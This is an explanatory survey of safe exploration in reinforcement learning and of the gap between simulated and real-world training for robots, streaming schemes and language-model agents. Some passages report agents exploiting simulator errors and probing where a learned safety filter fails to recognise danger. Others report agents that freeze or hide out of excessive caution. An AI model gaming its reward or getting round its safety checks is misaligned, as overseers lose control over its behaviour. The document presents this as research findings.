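Many methods keep a safe set, the states or actions that the learner can currently show to be safe, and enlarge it step by step. Much of this work builds on SafeOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues published in 2015. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe and measures how safe it is. It then adds nearby settings that must also be safe if safety changes only gradually between settings.

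Suppose an agent controls a large fan in a server room, and the fan's vibration must never exceed 5 mm/s. The vibration is normally 2 mm/s, but the mounting resonates at 65% of full speed, where the vibration would reach 7 mm/s. On either side of this peak, it falls by 0.2 mm/s per percentage point of speed until it returns to 2 mm/s. The fan is therefore unsafe between 55% and 75% of full speed.

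The agent doesn't know about the resonance. It knows only that 20% is a safe speed and that the vibration changes by at most L = 0.2 mm/s per percentage point. After measuring the vibration v(x) at speed x, it can add every speed x′ for which

v(x) + L · |x − x′| ≤ 5

If the measurements are exact and the agent always tests the highest speed in its safe set, it makes these tests:

| Speed tested | Vibration | Highest speed now known to be safe |
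|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 mm/s | 35% |
| 35% | 2 mm/s | 50% |
| 50% | 4 mm/s | 55% |
| 55% | 5 mm/s | 55% |

The agent finds the exact limit in four tests, and the vibration never exceeds 5 mm/s. If the measurements are noisy, SafeOpt uses the upper end of a confidence interval instead of v(x), so it needs more tests and stops slightly short of the limit.

### Safe settings beyond a gap

Speeds above 75% are also safe, and cooling the room may require them on the hottest days, but this agent will never try them. The fan could go from 50% to 90% without damage if it passed through the resonance quickly, but the agent cannot learn that 90% is safe from measurements at or below 55%, however many it takes.

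The agent needs information from somewhere else. If an engineer tells it that 90% is also a safe speed, one test at that speed is enough to add every speed down to 75%.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, describe the same limit for vehicles and robots that have to learn how they respond to commands. Their agent keeps track of every model of its own dynamics that fits the data so far. It follows a plan only if the plan obeys the constraints and ends in a known safe region under all of these models. Among these plans, it prefers one that would lead somewhere informative under at least one model. The agent learns something even if it ends up somewhere else, because that shows the model was wrong.

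Prajapat and colleagues prove that, in finite time, the agent can identify every safe policy connected to the starting set of known safe policies, up to a small tolerance. A policy is connected if a known safe policy could be gradually changed into it, with every version along the way also safe. The guarantee leaves out safe policies that aren't connected because the agent could find them only by running policies that might be unsafe.

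### What safe data can't check

These guarantees depend on the agent knowing L, or a similar bound, in advance. Suppose the fan's engineers had set L to 0.1 instead of 0.2. After the test at 20%, the agent would consider every speed up to 50% safe. At 50% it would measure 4 mm/s, an average rise of only 0.07 mm/s per percentage point, which is consistent with L = 0.1. It would then consider 60% safe, test it, and cause a vibration of 6 mm/s.

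That test would reveal the error, but running it would break the limit. As in off-policy evaluation, data can show that an assumed L is too small but cannot confirm that it is large enough.

Setting L too high is safer but slower. With L = 0.4, the fan agent reaches just below 49% after four tests, and each further test only halves the remaining distance to 55%.

More advanced methods use more flexible assumptions but have the same weakness. Prajapat and colleagues assume a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics, measured against a family of smooth functions that the designer chooses. If the real dynamics change more sharply than this bound allows, the proof no longer applies, and the agent's data may not show that.

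### Limits on total harm

The agent can't cross the gap in the fan example because the constraint applies to each test. Many methods instead limit the total harm the agent expects to do in an episode, so it can take some risks.

Huang, Yang and Liang showed in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) that agents may need little extra data to explore safely. They studied agents that explore first and only later find out which task to perform. If such an agent starts with a policy known to be safe, it needs as many episodes as the best methods without a safety constraint, up to a constant factor.

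This is possible for the same reason that the bank in the previous section could lend to a few unfamiliar borrowers. If the known policy causes less harm than the limit allows, the agent can use the difference for exploration. With the bank's figures, it could explore in about one episode in 19. No part of the environment is then completely off limits. But constant factors can matter in practice, since an agent that explores that rarely takes 19 times as long to collect the same exploratory data. Such a limit is also unsuitable for a system where even one failure is unacceptable.

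Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, apply a limit on expected harm to robots. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a prior policy that is safe but mediocre, perhaps because engineers trained it in a simulator. The agent also learns a model of its environment and estimates how uncertain that model is. At step t, it may take its own action a in state s only if

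c + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

Here c is the harm done so far in the episode, and d is the most harm allowed in the episode. Q(s, a) is a deliberately high estimate of the harm still to come if the agent takes action a and then hands over to the prior policy, and γᵗ gives later harm less weight. For example, if d is 10 and c is 4, the agent may take an action whose second term is 5. If the second term is 7, the prior policy has to act instead.

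The agent plans in its learned model, where a simulated run ends when the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. This teaches the agent to keep control whenever it can safely do better itself.

SOOPER also gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Without this bonus, the agent might stay inside its first safe set. If the fan agent found that 30% was the cheapest of its known safe speeds, it would have no reason to test 35%, and it might never learn that 50% was even cheaper.

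Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the limit on expected harm and the agent's average regret per episode shrinks towards zero, so the agent approaches the best policy that the constraint allows. The proof again requires known bounds on smoothness. It also assumes that, from every state, the prior policy would do no more harm on average than the best policy. This lets the agent try parts of the best policy and hand over to the prior policy at any point without exceeding the limit. The assumption is strong because a policy that is safe where it usually operates may fail to recover in states it has never visited.

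In the experiments, the agent estimated its uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, which does not guarantee the bounds the proof needs. It nevertheless stayed within the limit throughout training on five simulated tasks whose real dynamics differed from those the prior policy had learned. It also stayed within the limit on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. After training, the car earned about twice the reward it had earned with the prior policy.

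### Agents that stop moving

An agent may also fail to learn a task it could perform safely, because it overestimates the danger. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen to a given position. They used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a common method that maximises reward while trying to keep expected harm below a set limit. Dropping the pen counted as a harm of 1 and could happen only once per attempt, so a limit of 0.01 allowed about one drop in 100 attempts.

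As the researchers lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but got worse at the task. At 0.01, it learned nothing about turning the pen and stopped moving.

Mani and colleagues attribute this to the agent's early experience. An untrained hand often drops the pen, and the resulting penalties discourage it from trying the movements it would need to improve. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that here much of the discouragement comes from a penalty the designers set. However, the experiment does not show that any policy could turn the pen while dropping it in only 1% of attempts. If none could, keeping still was the correct response to the limit.

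A second experiment shows this more clearly. An agent had to cross a small island to reach a goal without stepping into the water, which ended the episode with a penalty. The program picked one of four maps at the start of each episode. An agent trained with DQN soon gave nearly every square a low value, including squares far from the water. It moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start and rarely reached the goal. When the researchers also told a second agent how far each square was from the water, it learned the best routes, so safe routes existed and the first agent had misjudged the risk.

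Since an agent doesn't usually have this information, Mani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how many steps away the nearest danger was, and added its output to what the agent could observe. They compared this with ordinary CPO, using a looser limit of 0.1 for the hand:

| | CPO | CPO with danger estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand: reward | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Robot hand: drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
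| Simulated driving: successful trips | 9% | 47% |
| Simulated driving: total harm during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |

The agent became safer and more successful, although results varied greatly between the five runs. Periodically resetting the agent's network, an earlier remedy for the lasting influence of early experience, did not work as well. On the island, resetting caused many more failures without improving performance much.

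### A safe set that shrinks

SafeOpt's safe set never shrinks as long as its assumptions hold, but a safe set learned by a neural network can. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) trained agents on simple navigation tasks. Each agent learned a safe set from demonstrations, some that reached the goal and some that broke the rules, and then practised within that set.

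In a task where the agent had to steer around a block, it earned no reward if it started with fewer than 125 demonstrations. Steering through a narrow passage required at least 50 demonstrations. When the agent controlled its acceleration instead of its speed, it could not learn to go around the block reliably with any number of demonstrations the researchers tried.

An agent with few demonstrations often failed to reach the goal. After each round of failures, the network classified fewer states as safe, so the agent moved less and failed again. After 50 updates in the block task, the safe set had almost disappeared and the agent stayed at its starting point.

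The researchers' remedy, optimistic forgetting, discards recent episodes in which the agent received too little reward. With this change, the agent learned to steer around the block from 25 demonstrations, and the version that controlled acceleration succeeded with 125. However, the discarded episodes may include collisions as well as harmless failures to reach the goal, so the agent could lose real evidence of danger along with the false alarms.

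### Safe but less successful

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first use simulation to train a safety policy whose only purpose is to keep the system out of danger. A second policy then learns to reach goals, and the safety policy takes over whenever the estimated risk is too high.

In a test of the safety policy, a cart had to move to various positions on a track while balancing a pole. With the policy, the cart reached the goal in about 70% of attempts, compared with 98% for a standard method without it. But the standard method made far more mistakes while learning. With the policy, none of the 12 training runs had more than 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and some had none.

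The 28-point difference may be only partly due to a failure to learn. Some goals were close to the ends of the track, which the safety policy stopped the cart from approaching. Switching between the policies also made the cart slower to reach its goals. In a similar test with a simulated drone, the success rate was almost as high with the safety policy as without it, but varied more from run to run.

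The designers can trade some success for safety by choosing when the safety policy takes over. The cart made no mistakes in any run under the strictest setting, but it reached few of its goals. It reached more goals under the loosest setting but made many more mistakes.

The results also depended on how well the safety policy had been trained. One pretrained safety policy allowed no mistakes in three runs, while another allowed more than 25. At the setting with the best balance, the cart made mistakes only while the safety policy was in control. The policy had taken over too late, in situations that were probably too rare in its training. A restriction that relies on a learned policy can therefore also suffer from poor training coverage.

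### Forgetting dangers

An agent that has learned to avoid a danger stops collecting data about it. In the 2016 paper *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton and colleagues found that agents with neural networks tend to return to disastrous states periodically, even in toy problems. As such an agent improves, its recent experience contains fewer disasters, and its network gradually loses what it learned from them. The agent in the T-Maze unlearned the signal in a similar way. Lipton and colleagues' solution was to train a second network to recognise states that come shortly before a disaster, and to penalise the agent for entering them.

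Another solution is a safety filter, also called a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions. If the filter stays in place and works, the agent doesn't need to remember the danger. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four hours and block any catastrophic action. A program trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over.

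When catastrophes were easy to recognise, a learned filter that blocked dangerous actions prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. An agent that received only penalties kept causing catastrophes, which Saunders and colleagues attributed to forgetting. When catastrophes were more complex, the filter prevented many but not all of them, and the agent found situations in which the filter failed to recognise the danger. A learned filter therefore has to withstand an agent that searches for reward even where the filter makes errors. Saunders and colleagues also calculated that harder environments would need far more human labour than was practical.

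### Removing the filter

Later work looked at what happens when the filter is removed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents on six grid puzzles, such as crossing an area with patrolling robots, in which the agent could see only part of its situation. Their filter, called a shield, blocked any action that could lead to a forbidden state or a dead end. This required information about which moves were possible in the puzzle, but not about how likely each outcome was.

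In some runs the shield remained on. In others, the researchers removed it after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes, either all at once or by applying it less and less often. The 2022 results, averaged over the six puzzles, count each episode in which the agent broke a safety rule:

| | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
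| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

When the shield was removed suddenly, the agent broke a rule in almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes, because it had never been able to try the forbidden actions and had no experience of their consequences. When the shield was removed gradually, the agent occasionally tried a forbidden action and received a penalty, while the shield still blocked most of the others. It learned what the shield had been preventing through these 27 violations.

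In both cases, the agents kept earning more reward than agents that had never had a shield, because they had already found the goals, which unshielded agents seldom reached. In one puzzle, agents without a shield learned to hide in a corner where the patrolling robots could not catch them. They scored about −100, while the best possible score was 991. A shield can therefore prevent excessive caution as well as accidents, because an agent that never gets caught has less reason to hide.

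### A drone that came to depend on its filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared more combinations on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The filter predicted the drone's path over the next 20 steps and replaced any command that could lead to a violation with the closest safe command. During training, the agent could also receive a penalty equal to the square of the filter's correction times a constant α.

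The researchers then tested every agent both with and without the filter. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

Using the filter only after training lowered the score from 222 to 200. Part of this loss was unavoidable, because the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure of eight and a drone that followed the path perfectly would leave that area. But an agent trained with the filter scored 214 under the same restrictions, so the agent trained without it could have done better. Because that agent had no experience of the filter, it kept giving commands that the filter had to correct, which made the flight jerky.

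Using the filter only in training was much worse. With α = 1, the score fell from 214 to 31 without the filter. The agent had learned from records that paired its own command with the result of the filter's safer command. If the agent asked for too much thrust and the filter reduced it, the good result reinforced asking for too much.

A larger penalty prevented this by encouraging the agent to choose commands that the filter would not change. At α = 10, the average score was the same with and without the filter, although the scores without it varied a lot. But every agent in the 2024 study, including those with the largest penalties, broke safety rules when it flew without the filter, so an agent that still performs well without its filter may not be safe.

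Using the filter in both training and deployment worked best. It reduced the share of training steps with a violation from 83% to 0.2%, and the agent needed less experience to reach a good score. On a real drone, agents trained this way with α = 1 scored 316 out of 375 on average, compared with 264 for agents trained with no filter or penalty. However, agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for breaking the rules scored 312, so most of the improvement was possible without filtering during training.

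### When a filter costs nothing

An agent's lack of data about the actions its filter blocks does no harm while the filter stays in place, because the agent can't take those actions. The same is true of the server agent's missing daytime data, since that agent both experiments and makes decisions only at night.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that a permanent filter need not lower the best performance an agent can reach. The paper calls a filter perfect if it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it.

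The best safe policy takes only safe actions, so a perfect filter never changes them, and the agent can still learn the policy. No policy can do better with the filter on, because the filter makes every policy safe.

This is consistent with the fan example, where a safety rule kept the agent from ever finding the higher speeds, because the theorem assumes the safe actions are already known. A perfect filter for the fan would allow 90% from the start. The agent using SafeOpt stops at 55% because it has to find out for itself which speeds are safe. A filter that also blocks some safe actions may block one that the best policy needs.

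The theorem also requires the agent to start every training episode in a state from which it can stay safe. If the learning algorithm would succeed in an ordinary environment, the theorem establishes what the agent can eventually achieve, but not how long this will take.

Real filters only approximate a perfect one. Oh and colleagues tested two of them on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in circles without hitting anything. One filter allowed an action only if the car could still come to a safe stop afterwards. With this filter, the car had no accidents in any of five training runs on either task. It earned at least as much reward as a car without a filter, and on the circle task it learned faster and earned more. The other filter relied on a neural network's estimate of the danger. With it, the car still had some accidents, but fewer than with no filter.

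The first filter works because a stopped car is safe, but many systems have no equivalent safe state. In the experiments by Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues, both the pole and the drone would fall if the controller did nothing, so the researchers had to rely on a learned safety policy that sometimes failed.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Turning Safety into Competence*, 2026) extended the theorem to contests between two robots. In their game, two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They proved that if both players train with perfect filters, keep them on and reach an equilibrium, neither can do better by switching to another safe policy.

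In simulation, robots trained with learned filters won more often than those trained with any of eight other safety methods, and a real robot also did well against a human opponent. However, the proof covers only opponents that also play safely, so a reckless one might still find a weakness.

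## The gap between simulation and the real world

In a simulator, an agent can crash a drone ten thousand times without breaking anything, so engineers can let it try any action. But it can explore only the simulated world. If that world differs from the real one, the agent can learn the wrong lesson even with plenty of data on every action.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two things that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the world. The performance gap is the difference that this makes to a particular policy π:

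performance gap = | V_sim(π) − V_real(π) |

where V is the policy's value. No simulator is perfect, but a policy that copes with many versions of the world can have a small performance gap even if the simulator is inaccurate.

### Sources of error

Simulators differ from reality in several ways:

- They simplify physics. Many treat objects as perfectly rigid and reduce contact to a few points, so a simulated grasp may hold where a real one slips. Few include the battery, although a drop in voltage weakens the motors.
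- Their sensors are too clean. Simulators often add random noise of a fixed size, while a real depth camera is less accurate at some distances and on some surfaces.
- Real motors respond late, and real networks delay or lose messages.
- Simulated people usually follow set patterns of movement and react in simple ways.
- A simulator contains only the objects and situations that its designers included, which leaves out many rare events.

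*Physical AI* (2026) adds that a simulator may count failures as successes. For example, it may count a part as correctly inserted because it reached the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

Safety measures can also widen the gap. Engineers often confine a real robot with virtual walls that the simulator lacked, so the robot first encounters them in deployment, like the drone that had trained without its safety filter.

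### How agents exploit the errors

An agent that searches for the highest simulated reward tends to find behaviors whose reward the simulator overestimates. Suppose a robot has 100 gaits that are equally fast in reality, and the simulated speed of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%. The gait that is fastest in simulation will look about 25% faster than it is. With 10,000 gaits, the figure is about 39%, so a more thorough search makes the overestimate worse.

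An offline agent can correct such an overestimate once it starts to practise, but an agent in a simulator gets the same false reward every time it tries the action.

Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate video of what would happen next. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested several on 240 action sequences from four policies for two-armed robots. The earlier simulators sometimes showed a failed grasp as a success, which mostly raised the scores of weak policies. According to a line fitted to the results, a policy with a real success rate of 10% scores 18%, while one with a real success rate of 90% scores 91%. The real success rates here came from a conventional simulator, not from physical robots. An agent trained in a simulator with these errors would be rewarded for some of its failures.

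### Domain randomisation

A common remedy is to train the agent in many slightly different simulators:

1. The engineers choose a range for each uncertain parameter, such as mass, friction, delay or lighting.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a value for each parameter at random.
3. The agent acts in the resulting world and updates its policy.
4. After many episodes, the engineers deploy the policy on the real system.

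The agent maximises its average value over all the sampled worlds, E[ V_ξ(π) ], where ξ is the list of parameters, instead of its value in a single world. If the real parameters lie inside the ranges, the real world is roughly one more sample.

For example, suppose that a robot corrects its position at each step by θ times its current error, and that its motor multiplies this correction by an unknown strength b. Then

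error(k+1) = (1 − b·θ) · error(k)

An agent trained only with b = 1 learns θ = 1, which removes the error in one step. But if the real motor has b = 2.2, the robot overshoots, and the error grows by 20% at every step.

Now suppose the agent trains on a range of strengths and picks the θ that does best in the worst case, which is 2 divided by the sum of the lowest and highest strengths. (Domain randomisation normally uses the average instead of the worst case, but the trade-off is similar.)

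| Strengths in training | θ | Error left after each step if b = 1 | Error left after each step if b = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0% | 120% |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.67 | 33% | 47% |
| 0.1 to 10 | 0.20 | 80% | 56% |

Training on the middle range works for both motors. Training on the widest range does too, but it makes the robot very cautious. If the motor's strength b is 1, the robot needs 21 steps to bring the error below 1%, compared with five after training on the middle range and one if it knows b exactly. Too narrow a range is worse because the error can grow. If b were 4, an agent trained on the middle range would increase the error by two thirds at every step.

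Training on a wide range reduces an agent's performance less if the agent can adapt. In the example, the robot can work out b from one noiseless step and then set θ to 1/b. Aljalbout and colleagues describe rapid motor adaptation, in which the agent learns in simulation to infer how its surroundings behave and adjusts its actions accordingly. Another method starts with a narrow range and widens it as the agent succeeds.

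However, randomisation varies only what the simulator includes. If every simulated object is rigid, varying mass and friction will not produce one that folds like a towel.

Drone racing is one of the clearest successes. In 2023, drones with policies trained in simulation beat human champions on real courses, and Aljalbout and colleagues credit domain randomisation as part of the method. Researchers have since trained drones to race at high speed using camera images. Racing may suit simulation because a drone that flies well avoids contact, which is one of the hardest things to simulate.

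### Fitting a simulator to real data

Engineers can also make the simulator itself more accurate. They record a real run, replay the same actions in the simulator, and look for the parameters that bring the simulated states closest to the recorded ones. One measure of the remaining mismatch over T steps is the offline replay error:

(1/T) · Σ ‖ s_sim(t) − s_real(t) ‖²

A small replay error shows that the simulator is accurate for runs like the recorded one, but engineers often record only cautious runs. Suppose they fly a new drone at around 1 m/s and measure a drag of 0.2 newtons. Drag might be proportional to speed or to its square. Between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s, the two laws differ by about 0.02 newtons at most, so both fit the data well. At 10 m/s, the linear law predicts 2 newtons of drag and the square law predicts 20.

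Control engineers call this a lack of excitation. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with hinges and joints, whose movement is hard to infer from recordings in which nobody moved them. A neural network that corrects the simulator's predictions helps with effects the simulator leaves out, but it learns its corrections from the same recordings.

The missing data may be the most important. Research on agents that plan with a learned model has found that a model works better when it is accurate near high-reward behaviour than when it is equally accurate everywhere. For a racing drone, high-reward behaviour means flying fast.

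Some methods therefore run exploratory actions on the real robot to identify the parameters that matter. Others deploy the policy, refit the simulator to the results and train again. Both carry some of the risk that training in simulation was meant to avoid.

### The Puffer trial

Video streaming is an unusually good test of simulation because researchers can try many policies on real users at little risk. Puffer, a public website that streams live television, splits each programme into short chunks and stores each chunk in several sizes. Larger versions look better but take longer to arrive, and the video stalls if the viewer's buffer runs out.

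Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, randomly assigned each visit to one of five schemes for choosing the size of each video chunk, without telling viewers which one they had. The trial ran for eight months in 2019, and the main analysis covered 637,189 streams totalling 13.1 years of video.

| Scheme | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Simple rule based on how full the buffer is | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
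| MPC-HM | Planning, with a forecast from recent speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | The same, with more cautious forecasts | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | Policy learned in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | Planning, with forecasts learned from Puffer's own traffic | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

Pensieve had lower picture quality than the simple rule. It stalled slightly less, but the difference was within the margin of error. Fugu beat the simple rule on both measures.

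Fugu's neural network only predicts how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, and a conventional planner uses those predictions to choose which version of each chunk to send. Every download soon shows whether the prediction was right, so the network can learn from ordinary traffic under any of the schemes. Learning a whole policy by trial and error on real viewers would be much slower. Yan and colleagues calculated that it takes about two years of video to distinguish two schemes whose true performance differs by 15%.

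The comparison with Pensieve was not entirely fair, because Pensieve aimed for a high data rate and the other schemes aimed for picture quality. A second copy of Fugu, which the researchers trained in an emulator, was a better test of simulation. The emulator ran the real software over artificial connections that followed a public set of recorded speeds. With real viewers, this copy did far worse than every other scheme, including the original Fugu.

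The recorded speeds differed markedly from those on Puffer, but this was probably not the only problem. Retraining Pensieve on speeds recorded on Puffer improved it, but it still did significantly worse than BBA and Fugu.

### Bias in recorded traces

Recordings of real conditions can mislead because they depend on the policy that was running when they were made. A simulator of video streaming usually replays a trace, which is a record of the speeds a real viewer's connection achieved, and assumes the speeds would have been the same under any policy. But a connection takes time to reach full speed, so small chunks of video often arrive at a lower speed than large ones. A cautious policy that picks small chunks therefore leaves traces that make the connection look slower than it is.

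Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, correct this with data from a randomised trial. In the simplest version, the recorded speed is

speed = a(chunk size) · u

where u is the hidden quality of the connection and a depends only on the chunk size. Suppose that one scheme always picks small chunks and records an average of 2 megabits per second, while another always picks large ones and records 3. Because the trial assigned viewers at random, the average u is about the same for both schemes, so a must be 1.5 times as high for large chunks. A viewer who got 4 megabits per second with small chunks would have got 6 with large ones.

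The correction can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a large chunk contains 10 megabits and plays for two seconds. Plain replay predicts it will take 2.5 seconds to arrive, so the buffer will eventually run out. The corrected prediction is 1.7 seconds, which is short enough to keep up with playback.

The full method uses three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden conditions from the chosen size and the recorded speed. The second predicts from this estimate which scheme was running, and training pushes the first network towards estimates that make this prediction impossible. The third predicts what would happen under a different choice.

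On more than 230,000 Puffer streams, the method's predictions of how often an unseen scheme would stall were off by 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for plain replay and 29% to 187% for an ordinary neural network.

Alomar and colleagues then used their simulator to improve BOLA, an existing scheme that had stalled 82% more than BBA on slow connections. They evaluated over 150 versions of the two schemes in two days and put one version of BOLA on Puffer. There, BBA stalled 43% more than the new version, fairly close to the 58% that the corrected simulator had predicted for an earlier period. Plain replay had predicted that the new version would stall 34% more than BBA.

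The method can also handle problems where plain replay makes no sense. In a synthetic test with eight servers of different speeds, it predicted how long a job would have taken on another server with a median error of 24%. The median error was 124% for an ordinary neural network, which was trained on data showing each job on only one server.

The method needs a randomised trial of sufficiently different policies. If every scheme on Puffer had avoided large chunks, the data could not have shown the factor of 1.5. The hidden conditions must also not depend on the agent's choices, so the method cannot handle problems such as choosing a different route through the network.

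### Practising on slow connections

A scheme trained in simulation eventually won on Puffer. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Plume* that slow connections were rare in the training data. In two months of Puffer traces from 2021, fewer than 6.5% had an average speed below the data rate of the highest-quality video. An agent trained on randomly drawn traces therefore gets little practice on the connections where its choices matter most.

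In a simple version of the remedy, half the training traces are slow and half are fast. In simulation, this improved the agent's performance on slow connections without making it worse overall. An older technique, which has the agent learn more often from steps it predicted badly, did not help significantly. The agent still acted on the usual mix of traces, so it had few chances to act on a slow connection.

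Patel and colleagues used a more elaborate version to train a new scheme, Gelato, which ran on Puffer for more than a year. Gelato stalled 75% less than the scheme from *CausalSim* and 78% less than Fugu, with better picture quality. Its design was also new, so the choice of traces may not explain the whole improvement. But the result shows that an agent doesn't need to train on live traffic if it gets enough practice in difficult conditions in the simulator.

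### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Engineers may want to test a robot in simulation even when they train it on real data. Researchers usually judge such tests by the correlation r between simulated and real success rates across several policies. An r of 1 means that the simulated and real rates, when plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns short videos of a real room into a simulation. For general-purpose robot policies, which follow instructions in ordinary language, the correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9 across several scenes. Older simulated benchmarks correlated poorly with real performance. To get the best results, the researchers first had to train the policies briefly on simulated images, so that the artificial look of the scenes didn't reduce their performance.

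*RoboWorld* (2026) used a video-generating neural network to repeat a real-world contest between eight policies, and found a correlation of r = 0.989 between the simulated and real results. The correlation was lower with fewer trials, which covered fewer tasks and places. Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones, but *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.897.

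A high correlation does not mean that the success rates themselves are right. *SimFoundry* (2026) gives these results for three policies on two tasks:

| Policy | Stacking dishes, real | Stacking dishes, simulated | Storing a marker, real | Storing a marker, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% | 48% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 60% | 20% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

The correlations are 0.88 and 0.92, but one policy that never failed at stacking real dishes failed about two thirds of the time in simulation. These simulations are good enough for choosing between policies but not for estimating how often a robot will fail.

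Simulators err in both directions, so adding a fixed correction would not close the gap. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly inflated scores. All the starting positions in that test came from the kinds of situation the simulator had trained on, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

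There is less evidence on unfamiliar situations, but it is encouraging. The overview *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that the Veo simulator reached a correlation (r) of 0.86 for the strongest policy across several kinds of unfamiliar conditions. Researchers also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour, then reproduced what they found on the real robot.

These correlations mostly come from policies trained on real data. They may not hold for an agent trained in the simulator, because it will tend to exploit the simulator's errors.

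A small number of real trials can correct a simulated score. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs some trials both in reality and in simulation, and uses the difference to adjust the average of many more simulated trials. In one test, with 60 paired trials and up to 700 extra simulations, the correlation between paired results was 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. In another, the correlation was 0.59 and the method needed just over 20% fewer. When the correlation was low, the extra simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

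## Language-model agents trained in sandboxes

A language-model agent is a language model that can act by calling tools such as a web browser or a database. Like robots, these agents do much of their training in imitations of the places where they will work. Engineers can copy a website fairly closely, but the people who use it are harder to imitate. A sandbox also deliberately leaves out the harm that a mistake could do to outsiders.

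### How the agents practise

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, examine a typical sandbox, a set of airline and retail tasks from 2024 called τ-bench. An airline session goes like this:

1. A second language model plays the customer. It receives a written role, for example someone who wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle.
2. The simulated customer writes to the agent, which replies or calls a tool. The tools read and change a made-up database, and the agent has to follow the airline's rules.
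3. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the expected result. The agent passes or fails, with nothing in between.

τ-bench is a test, but developers also use simulated users to train agents. Other sandboxes contain mock websites and applications that the agent operates by clicking and typing. The tools can be imitations too. In some of the safety tests in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), another language model made up the result of every tool call.

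### Four kinds of gap

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that researchers who study such agents are rediscovering a problem that roboticists know well. They trace the performance gap between simulation and reality to the four parts of a Markov decision process:

| | Typical sandbox | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Clean requests, mostly in English | Typing errors, other languages, irrelevant text, faulty speech transcripts |
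| Actions | A few clearly different tools | Many overlapping tools, some with misleading names or poor descriptions |
| Transitions | Every tool call works at once | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete replies |
| Rewards | Right or wrong | Delay and cost matter as well |

Their main example concerns observations. Suppose a user asks in Chinese for a hotel in Beijing, and the booking tool accepts city names only in English. An agent may understand the request and pick the right tool, but then copy the city's name in Chinese, so the call fails. Liu and colleagues report these error rates from an earlier study:

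| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although they have probably seen far less Igbo text. This suggests that poor understanding of the language was not the main problem, which fits the explanation about copied values.

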